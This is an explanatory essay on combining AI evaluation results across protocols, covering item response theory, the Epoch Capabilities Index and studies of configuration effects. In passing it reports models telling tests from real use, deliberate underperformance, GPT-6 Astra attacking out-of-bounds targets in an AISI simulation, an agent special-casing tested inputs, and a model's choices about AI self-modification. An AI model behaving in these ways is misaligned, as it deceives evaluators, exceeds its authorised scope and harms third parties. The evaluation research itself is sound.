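# Whether AI evaluation results from different protocols can be combined into one model profile

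## What an evaluation score records and what a joint profile would be

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model tasks under set conditions, records its responses and turns them into a score. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as answering biology questions or breaking into a computer network. Safety evaluations measure whether a model could help someone cause harm, or would cause harm itself, and they often draw on capability tests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what happens when people use the model. Benchmarks test outputs by giving every model the same questions and marking the answers in the same way. Tests of use include red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how people do a task with and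 without the model's help. All of these tests measure proxies. To learn whether a model makes a biological attack easier, for example, evaluators measure things like the time people need to draw up a plan in a controlled exercise.

A developer runs many such tests on a new model, and outside organizations run more. Readers usually want one description of the model, but whether the results can be combined into one depends on what each score records.

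### The parts of a protocol

The protocol is everything about how an evaluator runs a test: the wording and order of the questions, the answer format, the scaffold, the memory state and the scoring rule.

People would naturally word the same question in many ways, but a benchmark question normally comes in a single hand-written phrasing, as Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position*. The evaluator therefore has no sample of the other phrasings.

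The prompt and scoring method can greatly change a model's score. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can let the model write its answer or read off the probability it gives to each option letter. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment with MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. The experiment kept the model's weights and the questions fixed and changed only the prompt template, the worked examples and the scoring method. One set-up gave 75.80%. Another, which looked for an answer letter in the first position after a chat-style prompt, gave 21.10%, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. The low score came from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring method, so it does not measure the model's knowledge. Among set-ups without such a mismatch, scores differed by only 2.00 points.

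A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, splits up tasks or combines its answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial in which changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of the models, though with only 15 tasks for each pairing of model and scaffold. From here on, a configuration means a model together with the scaffold, settings and prompt under which it runs. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, treats one base model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations.

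Memory state covers whatever the model can draw on from before the task began, including earlier conversations, stored notes and files. For agents, which work through many steps with tools, El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the initial file system and caches among the inputs to the test. A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), shows how the order of questions can matter. Its scripted test of a travel assistant starts by asking about a trip to Baltimore by public transport. A later prompt mentions a friend in a wheelchair and asks how the preferred option changes, which is unclear unless the earlier question came first.

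The scoring rule determines what counts as success. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gives two examples. On the agent benchmark AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts label the results, but GPT-4o ranks first when an automatic judge labels them. On tau2-bench, another agent benchmark, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points compared with scoring a single attempt.

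Some test conditions are unintended. For example, a task may look like a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### What a score estimates

Beneath every score lies the quantity P(y | x, c), the probability that the model gives response y to task x under conditions c. The conditions include the configuration and every other part of the protocol that can affect the response. The scoring rule then gives each response a mark v(x, y), and the score estimates an average of those marks:

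score(c) = Σₓ w(x) Σᵧ v(x, y) P(y | x, c)

Here w(x) is the weight of each task in the total. If two scores differ only in marking or task weights, an evaluator who has the saved responses can mark or weight them again, but if the scores differ in c, the evaluator has to rerun the model.

Changing only the task weights can change what a ranking measures. Huang compares two top entries on SWE-bench, a set of 500 software problems. Their success rates are 0.792 and 0.788, a difference of two problems. Weighting each software repository equally, instead of each problem, changes the quantity on which the two entries are compared. Using a margin of two percentage points, Huang's procedure compared all 45 pairs among the ten leading entries. It found stable differences in 5 pairs and could not resolve 39 with the available data. The result for the remaining pair depended on the weighting.

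The formula has no term for the model alone. A claim about the base model, on Huang's account, needs a design with several scaffolds for each model and several models for each scaffold. Without that, the score describes a configuration. Jo and Wilson make a related point with a sum. In simplified notation, the observed result on a question is

θ + s + r + g + ε

where θ is the ability that the question is meant to measure, s is a shift from phrasing, r a shift from settings such as sampling temperature, g a shift from context such as the system prompt, and ε is random error. Repeated runs average out ε. They do nothing to the other shifts, which return every time the conditions do.

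This way of writing the score assumes there is an ability θ separate from the conditions. To identify θ in their worked case, Jo and Wilson explicitly assume that the shifts from phrasing average to zero over all the natural phrasings of a question. An evaluator who has only one phrasing cannot check this assumption.

### How strong a profile can be

A joint profile is a single description of a model from which we can derive its results under every protocol considered. The weakest version is a table that lists the model's result under each protocol. Because it only lists results, this table always exists, but we can't use it to predict the result under a protocol it leaves out.

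Compressing the table into one number removes information without making the table stronger. NIST tested its applications with scripted prompts, with red-teaming, and with people using them in realistic settings. On a scale where 10 is the greatest risk, the travel assistant's scores for problems of validity and reliability were 0.72 with scripted prompts, 2.88 with red-teaming and 2.36 in realistic use. Its overall score was 2.88, the highest of the three. For an application about television shows, the overall score matched the result from realistic use, and for a meal planner it matched the result from scripted prompts. NIST cautions against comparing the applications, since each had a different task. But even for a single application, a reader who sees only the overall score cannot tell which kind of testing exposed the problem.

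A stronger profile is a single joint distribution that does not depend on the protocol. A joint distribution gives a probability for every combination of answers to a set of questions. Adding up these probabilities over the answers to the other questions gives a question's marginal, which is the distribution of answers to that one question. Unlike a table, this profile can be wrong. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when a question is asked on its own and 75% of the time when it follows some other question, no single joint distribution can have both figures as that question's marginal probability of "yes".

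The most demanding kind of profile describes each model by a few latent traits, which are unobserved quantities, such as general capability, that an analyst infers from the pattern of scores. The models' values on these traits, together with facts about the tests, must reproduce the whole table of scores.

Even if a joint distribution exists, the data may not determine which one it is. Suppose a model passes test A with probability 0.9 and test B with probability 0.8, and nobody has run the two together. The probability that it passes both could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8. It is 0.7 if the failures never coincide, because the model then fails one test or the other with probability 0.3. It is 0.8 if the model fails A only when it also fails B.

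| How the failures fall | Passes both | Passes only A | Passes only B | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Independently | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Together as often as possible | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Every row fits the two pass rates exactly. More runs of each test alone would give more precise estimates of the 0.9 and the 0.8 but would not show which row is correct. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.72 chance of passing both tests, which is right for two fresh sessions with nothing in common. It can be badly wrong within one session, or where a shared cause, such as an unusual style of request, makes both failures more likely. If A and B test two safeguards, the last column matters most, and it ranges from zero to one in ten.

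Running both tests together would settle the question, but it would also create a new measurement context, meaning a set of questions asked together under one protocol, and the pass rates in that context may no longer be 0.9 and 0.8. A joint distribution always exists for two separate pass rates, but may not exist when evaluators ask three or more questions in overlapping groups.

### Why capability and propensity need different evidence

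A capability is what a model can do at its best, while a propensity is what it tends to do in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Reliable success under one fair protocol is therefore enough to establish a capability, but failure may come from a poor prompt, a missing tool or deliberate underperformance. For this reason, evaluators try to elicit the model's best performance, and when capability results disagree, it makes sense to give the most weight to the highest, provided it wasn't just a lucky run.

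That rule makes no sense for propensities, where the thing to estimate is how often a behaviour occurs across conditions like those of real use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a difference in mathematical form. More capability never lowers the chance of success in the standard models, but a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. They give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and make the chance of success proportional to

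σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is now the model's propensity, a sets how sharp the limits are, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The result is a hill with its top midway between the limits. In one of their illustrations, a model has to pick the pot with more money. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can favour red a good deal more before it errs.

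The team wrote easy questions to measure such tendencies, so that lack of ability would not hide the bias, whereas a capability test needs hard questions. In their experiments, propensities and capabilities together still predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Two recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced very different kinds of evidence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a capability test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an earlier propensity test, in which AISI told GPT-6 Astra only to complete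 a cyber evaluation and recorded whether it attacked targets that were out of bounds. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model did so through the software supply chain in 29.2% of simulations.

Multiplying these results would not give the probability of a successful unsanctioned attack. In the network test, the model was told to attack. In the propensity test, other language models simulated the whole environment, so the model faced no real system's defences. AISI also switched off cyber safeguards for both tests, and it notes that the network results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

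### Who relies on combined results

Developers release new models with system cards, documents that present results from many tests side by side. Government institutes add their own tests, and regulators read both. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them under "standardised protocols", but El Filali and Bedar observe that it gives little guidance on what those should be.

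The EU's voluntary Code of Practice specifies some of this. Under its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, developers who sign up send the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. They also explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across settings. The chapter lists capabilities and propensities separately, and the reported material so far amounts to a well-annotated table rather than a joint profile.

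Another provision of the Code lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and so take on lighter duties, if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A low score therefore helps the developer, and a set-up like the one that produced 21.10% on MMLU would make a model look safer than it is. The Code requires state-of-the-art testing and a safety margin for measurement error, but the comparison is still valid only if the two sets of scores mean the same thing, which listing them in a table does not ensure.

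Researchers disagree about when results from different protocols can be combined into one profile. Some hold that a single underlying scale, or a few latent traits, explains most of the pattern in scores, and they treat protocol differences as corrections to it. Others hold that a result applies only to the configuration tested and that any wider claim needs its own evidence. A third view, which borrows the idea of contextuality from quantum physics, is that some sets of results cannot be described jointly.

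## The view that one underlying scale explains scores from many tests

Examiners can compare students who sat different exams if the exams share some questions or some students sat both. They estimate each exam's difficulty and each student's ability together, and the shared questions or students put the estimates on one scale. Researchers who favour a single scale for AI models treat benchmarks the same way. In their view, a model's scores vary mainly because tests differ in difficulty, and changing the protocol only makes a test easier or harder.

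### Item response theory

The method behind this is item response theory, which researchers first developed for educational testing. An item is a single question or task. The simplest version goes back to Georg Rasch's work of 1960 and gives the probability that a model succeeds on an item as

P = σ(θ − β) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty and σ is again the S-shaped curve. A model has an even chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. We can rewrite the equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

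ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β

If the equation holds, the difference in log-odds between two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ on an item of difficulty β is (θ₁ − β) − (θ₂ − β), which equals θ₁ − θ₂. Because the difficulty cancels, an easy test and a hard test give the same comparison between the two models. Two protocols also give the same comparison if one makes every item harder by the same amount. This is the best argument for a latent trait, because the comparison would depend on the models and not on which tests were run.

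### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind its Epoch Capabilities Index:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope α_b sets how fast scores rise with capability. The more a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, the shallower the slope.

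Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 on the current scale but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point increase in capability raises the score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a gap in raw scores is hard to interpret without knowing the slope.

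Standard item response theory uses successes and failures on individual items, whereas the index uses each benchmark's average score. Ho and colleagues chose averages to cover more benchmarks, since many have no finer published results. One drawback they point out is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both makes it count twice in the fit, even though the split adds no new information about the models.

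### How overlapping models link tests

No model has been tested on every benchmark, so the fit depends on models that have been tested on some of the same ones. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and we have three scores from two models.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 12% |
| Model 2 | not tested | 50% |

We set the difficulty of A to 0. Model 1 scores 50% on A, so its capability is also 0. Its 12% on B corresponds to log-odds of about −2, which puts the difficulty of B at 2. Model 2 scores 50% on B, so its capability is 2. Nobody has run Model 2 on A, but the formula predicts a score of σ(2 − 0), or 88%.

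Model 1 links A and B because it has a score on both. Without its score on B, we would know that Model 1 is about level with A and Model 2 is about level with B, but not how A compares with B.

The prediction would fail if someone ran Model 2 on benchmark A and it scored 60%, because no capabilities and difficulties would then fit all four scores with slopes of 1. In an example this small, allowing the slopes to vary removes this check, because any four scores then fit perfectly as long as both benchmarks rank the two models in the same order. A serious test of the single scale needs far more scores than unknown values.

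GPT-2, from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would the weaker model before it. Recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Scores at either extreme barely distinguish one model from another, so comparing GPT-2 with a recent model requires a chain of links through the models and benchmarks in between. Each link adds its own error. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet.

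According to unofficial notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Despite the size of this collection, few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures are not comparable with Epoch's.

### Why someone has to choose the origin and the unit

In the example above we set the difficulty of A to 0. If we had chosen 100, every capability and difficulty would have been 100 higher, but the predicted scores would have stayed the same because the formula contains only the difference C − D. The unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged.

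The data cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the analyst sets both by convention. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and found that other anchors changed the results very little. The public index now instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values therefore have no margin of error, and the interval around any other model's value describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

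Convention alone cannot make the steps on the scale equal. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical with it, and can distort the distances. The 2025 paper offers some support for this worry. When its team replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good, with an R² (the share of variation the fit accounts for) of 0.868 against 0.864. The data therefore do not strongly favour one curve over another, and the choice of curve affects the distances between models more than their order.

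### The 2025 fit and the index now

For the original fit, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. These scores cover under a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit has 253 free values: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less the two fixed by convention. That leaves about five scores for each free value, enough that a single scale could have fitted the data poorly. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The estimated pace of progress also changed little when the team dropped benchmarks at random, with a median of 0.54 units a year over 100 trials, against 0.55 with every benchmark included.

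Ho and colleagues then compared capability with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median R² was 0.62.

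These results show that the scale captures something many tests share, but agreement between two measures of capability is a weak check when models improve so quickly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the price of AI services using a similar scale fitted to Epoch's score data. Zhu's scale rose closely with release date and correlated with Epoch's own index at 0.93. Zhu calls this the least informative part of the study, since almost any competent measure of capability would pass. Predicting scores on tests that were not used to fit the scale is a harder check.

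The index has changed since 2025, and by mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a new fitting method that gives a range of plausible values for each model and better-founded margins of error. The method also estimates noise separately for each benchmark. Because Epoch fits all the results together, a model's value can shift when new results arrive for other models.

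The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch enters 99.9% instead. A cut-off of 99% would give a lower value in log-odds (4.6 instead of 6.9), and Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cut-off affects the results.

The best models now score well above the old anchor of 150. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

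### What the formula requires of the data

Item response theory assumes conditional independence: once we know a model's ability, its result on one item tells us nothing more about its result on another. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then the product of the separate probabilities:

P(y₁, y₂, … | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) · P(y₂ | θ) · …

This assumption turns a latent trait into a joint profile. In the earlier example, pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8 did not determine the chance of passing both tests. With ability fixed, item response theory gives exactly 0.72. That figure follows from the assumption, even if no one has observed the two tests together. It will be wrong if a mistake on one question carries over to the next, if several questions rest on the same passage of text, or if a fault in the scaffold spoils a whole batch of tasks. In each case the fit also counts repeated evidence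 as new, so the margins of error are too small.

The formula also gives every model the same curve on a given benchmark, because D and α vary by benchmark but not by model. Two models of equal capability should therefore get equal scores on every benchmark, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the developers optimize for different things. The exceptions also cast doubt on conditional independence, since a model that beats its prediction on one coding benchmark will probably do so on others.

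The ranking of recent models can also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Epoch itself notes that a highly specialized model may be very capable in its own field but get a low general score.

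Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number captures a model's capabilities. They used one because hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks in this way and they wanted to see how far the simplest version would go. They suggest adding dimensions in future work. More dimensions would account for some of the differences between coding and vision, but the method would still need the same curve for every model with the same set of traits.

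Nor does the formula suit propensities, because the scores it predicts always rise with C.

### Which protocol effects an analyst can correct

Suppose a new answer format makes a benchmark harder. If the added difficulty is the same for every model, we can write it as δ and put it next to D:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α (C − D − δ)

A common shift adds the same amount, δ, to a benchmark's difficulty for every model. If the benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a new format adds 1 to the difficulty, a model with a capability of 2 falls from 88% to 73%, and a model with a capability of 0 falls from 50% to 27%. The drops are 15 and 23 percentage points, but both models lose exactly 1 in log-odds. Unequal drops in raw scores therefore don't prove that a protocol affects models differently. An analyst who has run a few models under both formats can estimate δ and use it to correct the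 scores of all the others.

With an interaction, δ differs from model to model. Suppose two models have capabilities of 2 and 1.5, so they score 88% and 82% under the old format. The new format takes 1 unit off the first model and nothing off the second, so they now score 73% and 82%. Adding the average loss of half a unit back to both gives estimates of 1.5 and 2, which puts them in the wrong order. Running more models under both formats would make the average more precise, but it would not give the loss for a model that has only taken the new version. Each model needs its own correction, which can only be found by running that model under both formats, and the correction is then unnecessary because its old-format score is known.

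Some interactions disappear on a different scale, as the unequal percentage drops did when we moved to log-odds, but a reversal of order remains under any rescaling that keeps higher scores above lower ones.

Changing the scoring rule sometimes leaves the order of agents almost unchanged and sometimes alters it. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents and rescored some of the saved runs under different rules. On HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks with many separate checks, only 0.17% of runs passed every check, but the average run passed 29.27% of them. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the corresponding figures were 15.1% and 34.0%. The order of the agents hardly changed on either benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.975 and 0.986. A shift common to all agents would produce this pattern, but a stable order does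 not prove that every agent shifted by the same amount, and HarveyAI-Lab had only five agents. On AgentRewardBench, Huang reported that replacing the human judges with an automatic one moved GPT-4o ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reversal that a new difficulty value for the benchmark cannot reproduce.

### Three ways to treat protocol differences

Analysts who build a single scale rarely control how the tests were run. They can accept scores from different set-ups, treat a benchmark as a new test whenever its method changes, or keep only the best result for each model.

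Epoch mostly accepts scores from different set-ups. It runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and takes the rest from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Where the 2025 dataset had results for a model under several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. They left out the many agent scaffolds built specially for SWE-bench Verified, since these could give an unrepresentative picture of a model. In Zhu's copy of the score data, from August 2026, 23.3% of the scores come from Epoch's own runs, 33.9% from independent leaderboards and 26.0% from the models' developers. The other 16.8% have no stated source.

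This approach does limited harm if set-ups vary at random, because the differences behave like noise and a model with many scores will have some favourable set-ups and some unfavourable ones. It can do more harm if some models consistently get favourable set-ups. For example, if a developer regularly reports its own models' scores under generous conditions, the fit cannot separate the conditions from the capability, and C rises for those models. Epoch acknowledges that developers may select flattering results, and it relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

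It is more careful to treat a changed benchmark as a new test. The revised version gets its own difficulty and slope, so the fit absorbs any shift common to all models. But this leaves fewer links in the data, because scores from the old and new versions no longer support each other directly, and the new version needs enough models with scores on other tests. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) faced a related problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* when they wanted to follow model quality over two years. The testing company Artificial Analysis rescales its composite score whenever it revises the component benchmarks, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a one-trait scale to the separate benchmark results instead.

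This treatment works only if the analyst knows that the method has changed. Epoch AI has found differences between its scores and those that others report for the same benchmark, and attributes them to evaluation settings. It often cannot find the exact cause because the people who run benchmarks do not state the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Krsteski and colleagues collected results for 343 models and 221 scaffolds. For each pair of model and benchmark, they kept the scaffold with the highest success rate, then fitted Rasch's equation to the results on individual tasks. Their ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's across 74 models. This is fairly good evidence for a common scale because the two groups handled scaffolds differently and worked at different levels of detail, although some benchmarks appear in both collections.

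Keeping a model's best result is a suitable way to measure capability, but it favours models that have been tested more often. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, whatever the scaffold. A single run will usually score within about five points of 60%, but the best of ten independent runs will average about 67%. The number of tries varies widely in this collection, from 192 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified to five on HarveyAI-Lab. An analyst could reduce the problem by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and using its score on a different set.

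None of the three treatments removes an interaction. Mixing set-ups leaves it in the noise or in C, and adding a new test entry accounts only for the part that all models share. Taking the best scaffold measures each model's best known configuration instead, which may be appropriate for assessing a capability but gives little information about how the model performs under any one protocol.

### When the linking benchmarks behave differently for different models

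Zhu looked for an interaction in the study's ten anchor benchmarks, where it would distort the scale most. Each anchor has enough scores from models released before and after July 2024 to connect the two periods. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing everything else on the scale.

Zhu then tested whether models with the same overall capability but different release years scored differently on each anchor. Nine of the ten anchors had enough data for the test, and six of those showed a difference. One likely reason is contamination, meaning that later models had seen the questions, or close copies, in their training data, though Zhu notes that models from different years also differ in other ways. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in 2025 by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores with those on which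 they do not. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. But that test averaged over models, so it could miss a benchmark that favours one generation over another.

Zhu refitted the scale without the six anchors. The 496 models in the comparison stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed. Zhu used those distances to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. When Zhu treated each capability estimate as exact, the estimated decline went from about 59% a year with all ten anchors to about 32% with four. The method Zhu had specified in advance, which allows for error in the capability estimates, gave a smaller change, from about 40% to 29%, and the data were consistent with no change.

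Either version of Zhu's scale could therefore be used to determine which of two models is more capable. But the two versions could lead to different conclusions about whether the gap between the models is negligible, which is a criterion for benchmark scores in the EU's Code of Practice.

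## The view that a result holds only for the configuration tested

Putting results on a single scale assumes that the model has an underlying value, which the test conditions disturb. Other researchers doubt that such a value exists. People only ever use a model inside some product, with particular instructions and tools, and these researchers count any difference between products as a fact about the model's behaviour. Their profile gives P(y | x, c) separately for every configuration c. This is the plain table of results again, but its supporters regard it as a complete description.

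*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) represents the unit behind any reported result as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (including the scaffold, prompts and memory), E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the person or institution that assigns the task. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on high-energy physics, separates six factors, including the provider that runs the model. Two providers can advertise the same model but use different system instructions or sample its answers differently.

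### The agent in its environment

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that evaluators of agents should study an "agent-in-environment" rather than a model. They start from equifinality, a term in the behavioural sciences for different processes that reach the same end. In one example, two coding agents must fix a bug. One writes special cases for the tested inputs, while the other repairs the general fault. Both pass every test, but only the second repair is likely to work on new inputs.

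They also put the point formally. Let π be an agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), M(π) its score, and φ(π) a property we care about, such as robustness. If there are two policies with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

then the score does not identify the property. Running the same test again would not help, because both agents would keep getting the same score. The evaluator needs another measurement, one that differs whenever φ differs.

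Reading an agent's sequence of actions or changing its environment can reveal behavior that a benchmark score does not show. Cherep and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which a simple controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. Under sensor noise, the learned controllers performed much worse, while the simple one kept working.

This argument proves that equal scores can hide different behaviour, but how much a change of configuration matters for current agents has to be measured. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested this by running every combination of five settings. They varied how much information the agent had about the task, whether it reasoned and kept its reasoning, how strongly it was prompted to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. They ran each of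 the 432 combinations five times on four scientific tasks.

More time increased the share of runs that finished at every model size, but it raised the average score only for the largest model and lowered it for the small and medium ones. These averages leave out unfinished runs, so extra time could lower them by letting weak runs finish. The pattern largely held, though, when the team compared only configurations that finished under every time limit. No single correction for "more time" would work here, because whether extra time raises or lowers the score depends on the model.

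The same experiment also shows that supporters of this view could mistake noise for an effect of configuration if they compare single runs. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished in some runs and failed to finish in others. Among serious attempts at the tasks, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that comparing configurations takes about five runs of each.

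### The same questions in five kinds of writing task

Preferences are harder to fit into a single profile than task scores. Earlier studies asked models to choose between pairs of options and concluded that models hold stable preferences, since the choices stayed the same when the wording and the order of the options changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choices also stay the same when the model is doing a different job.

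Trhlik and colleagues put the same questions to five models in five formats: a neutral comparison, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The news prompt, shown on the project's website, opened with "You are writing a news article", gave the two options, and told the model to write the article and declare which option it preferred. The neutral prompt had no such opening line and asked for a comparison. The model could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before choosing A or B.

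The first experiment covered 15 countries and six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country "has better vibes", and two were objective traits with published statistics, such as life expectancy. Each model answered 126,000 prompts. Comparing every pair of settings for each model and trait gave 300 comparisons, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of them (40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones). The number of significant differences per model ranged from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

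The team ran two controls on Llama-3.3-70B to test whether any change of prompt would have as much effect as changing the setting. Changing the setting had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for this model. Rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% significance threshold. The gap is large, although the team made few rewording comparisons and had picked the open-weight model most sensitive to the setting.

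The shifts also went in the same direction for every model, with each favouring the Global South more than its own average in video scripts and the Global North more in neutral comparisons. The neutral prompt is therefore not a baseline. An auditor who used only that prompt would find a model more favourable to the Global North than it is on average across the five settings.

In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different parts of the world, sums of money, animals saved and the model's own shutdown. The team gave each outcome a utility μ in each setting, with "no change" fixed at 0. Outcomes that the model chose more often got a higher μ. The overall order hardly changed between settings (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. In the school essay, Claude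 Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

An earlier study had also treated the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another as a stable property. Trhlik and colleagues measured this rate as |μ_A / μ_B|. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, though the typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55. The ratio also swings widely when μ_B is close to zero, but the rate at which the models traded money for a human life, with $1 million or $100 million as the fixed point, still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

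Forced choices may exaggerate such shifts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their preferences, and they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. If a model is almost indifferent, a slight influence can reverse its forced choice, which then looks like a changed preference. In the country experiment, Trhlik and colleagues guarded against this by counting only choices that stayed the same when they swapped the options, about 80% of the total.

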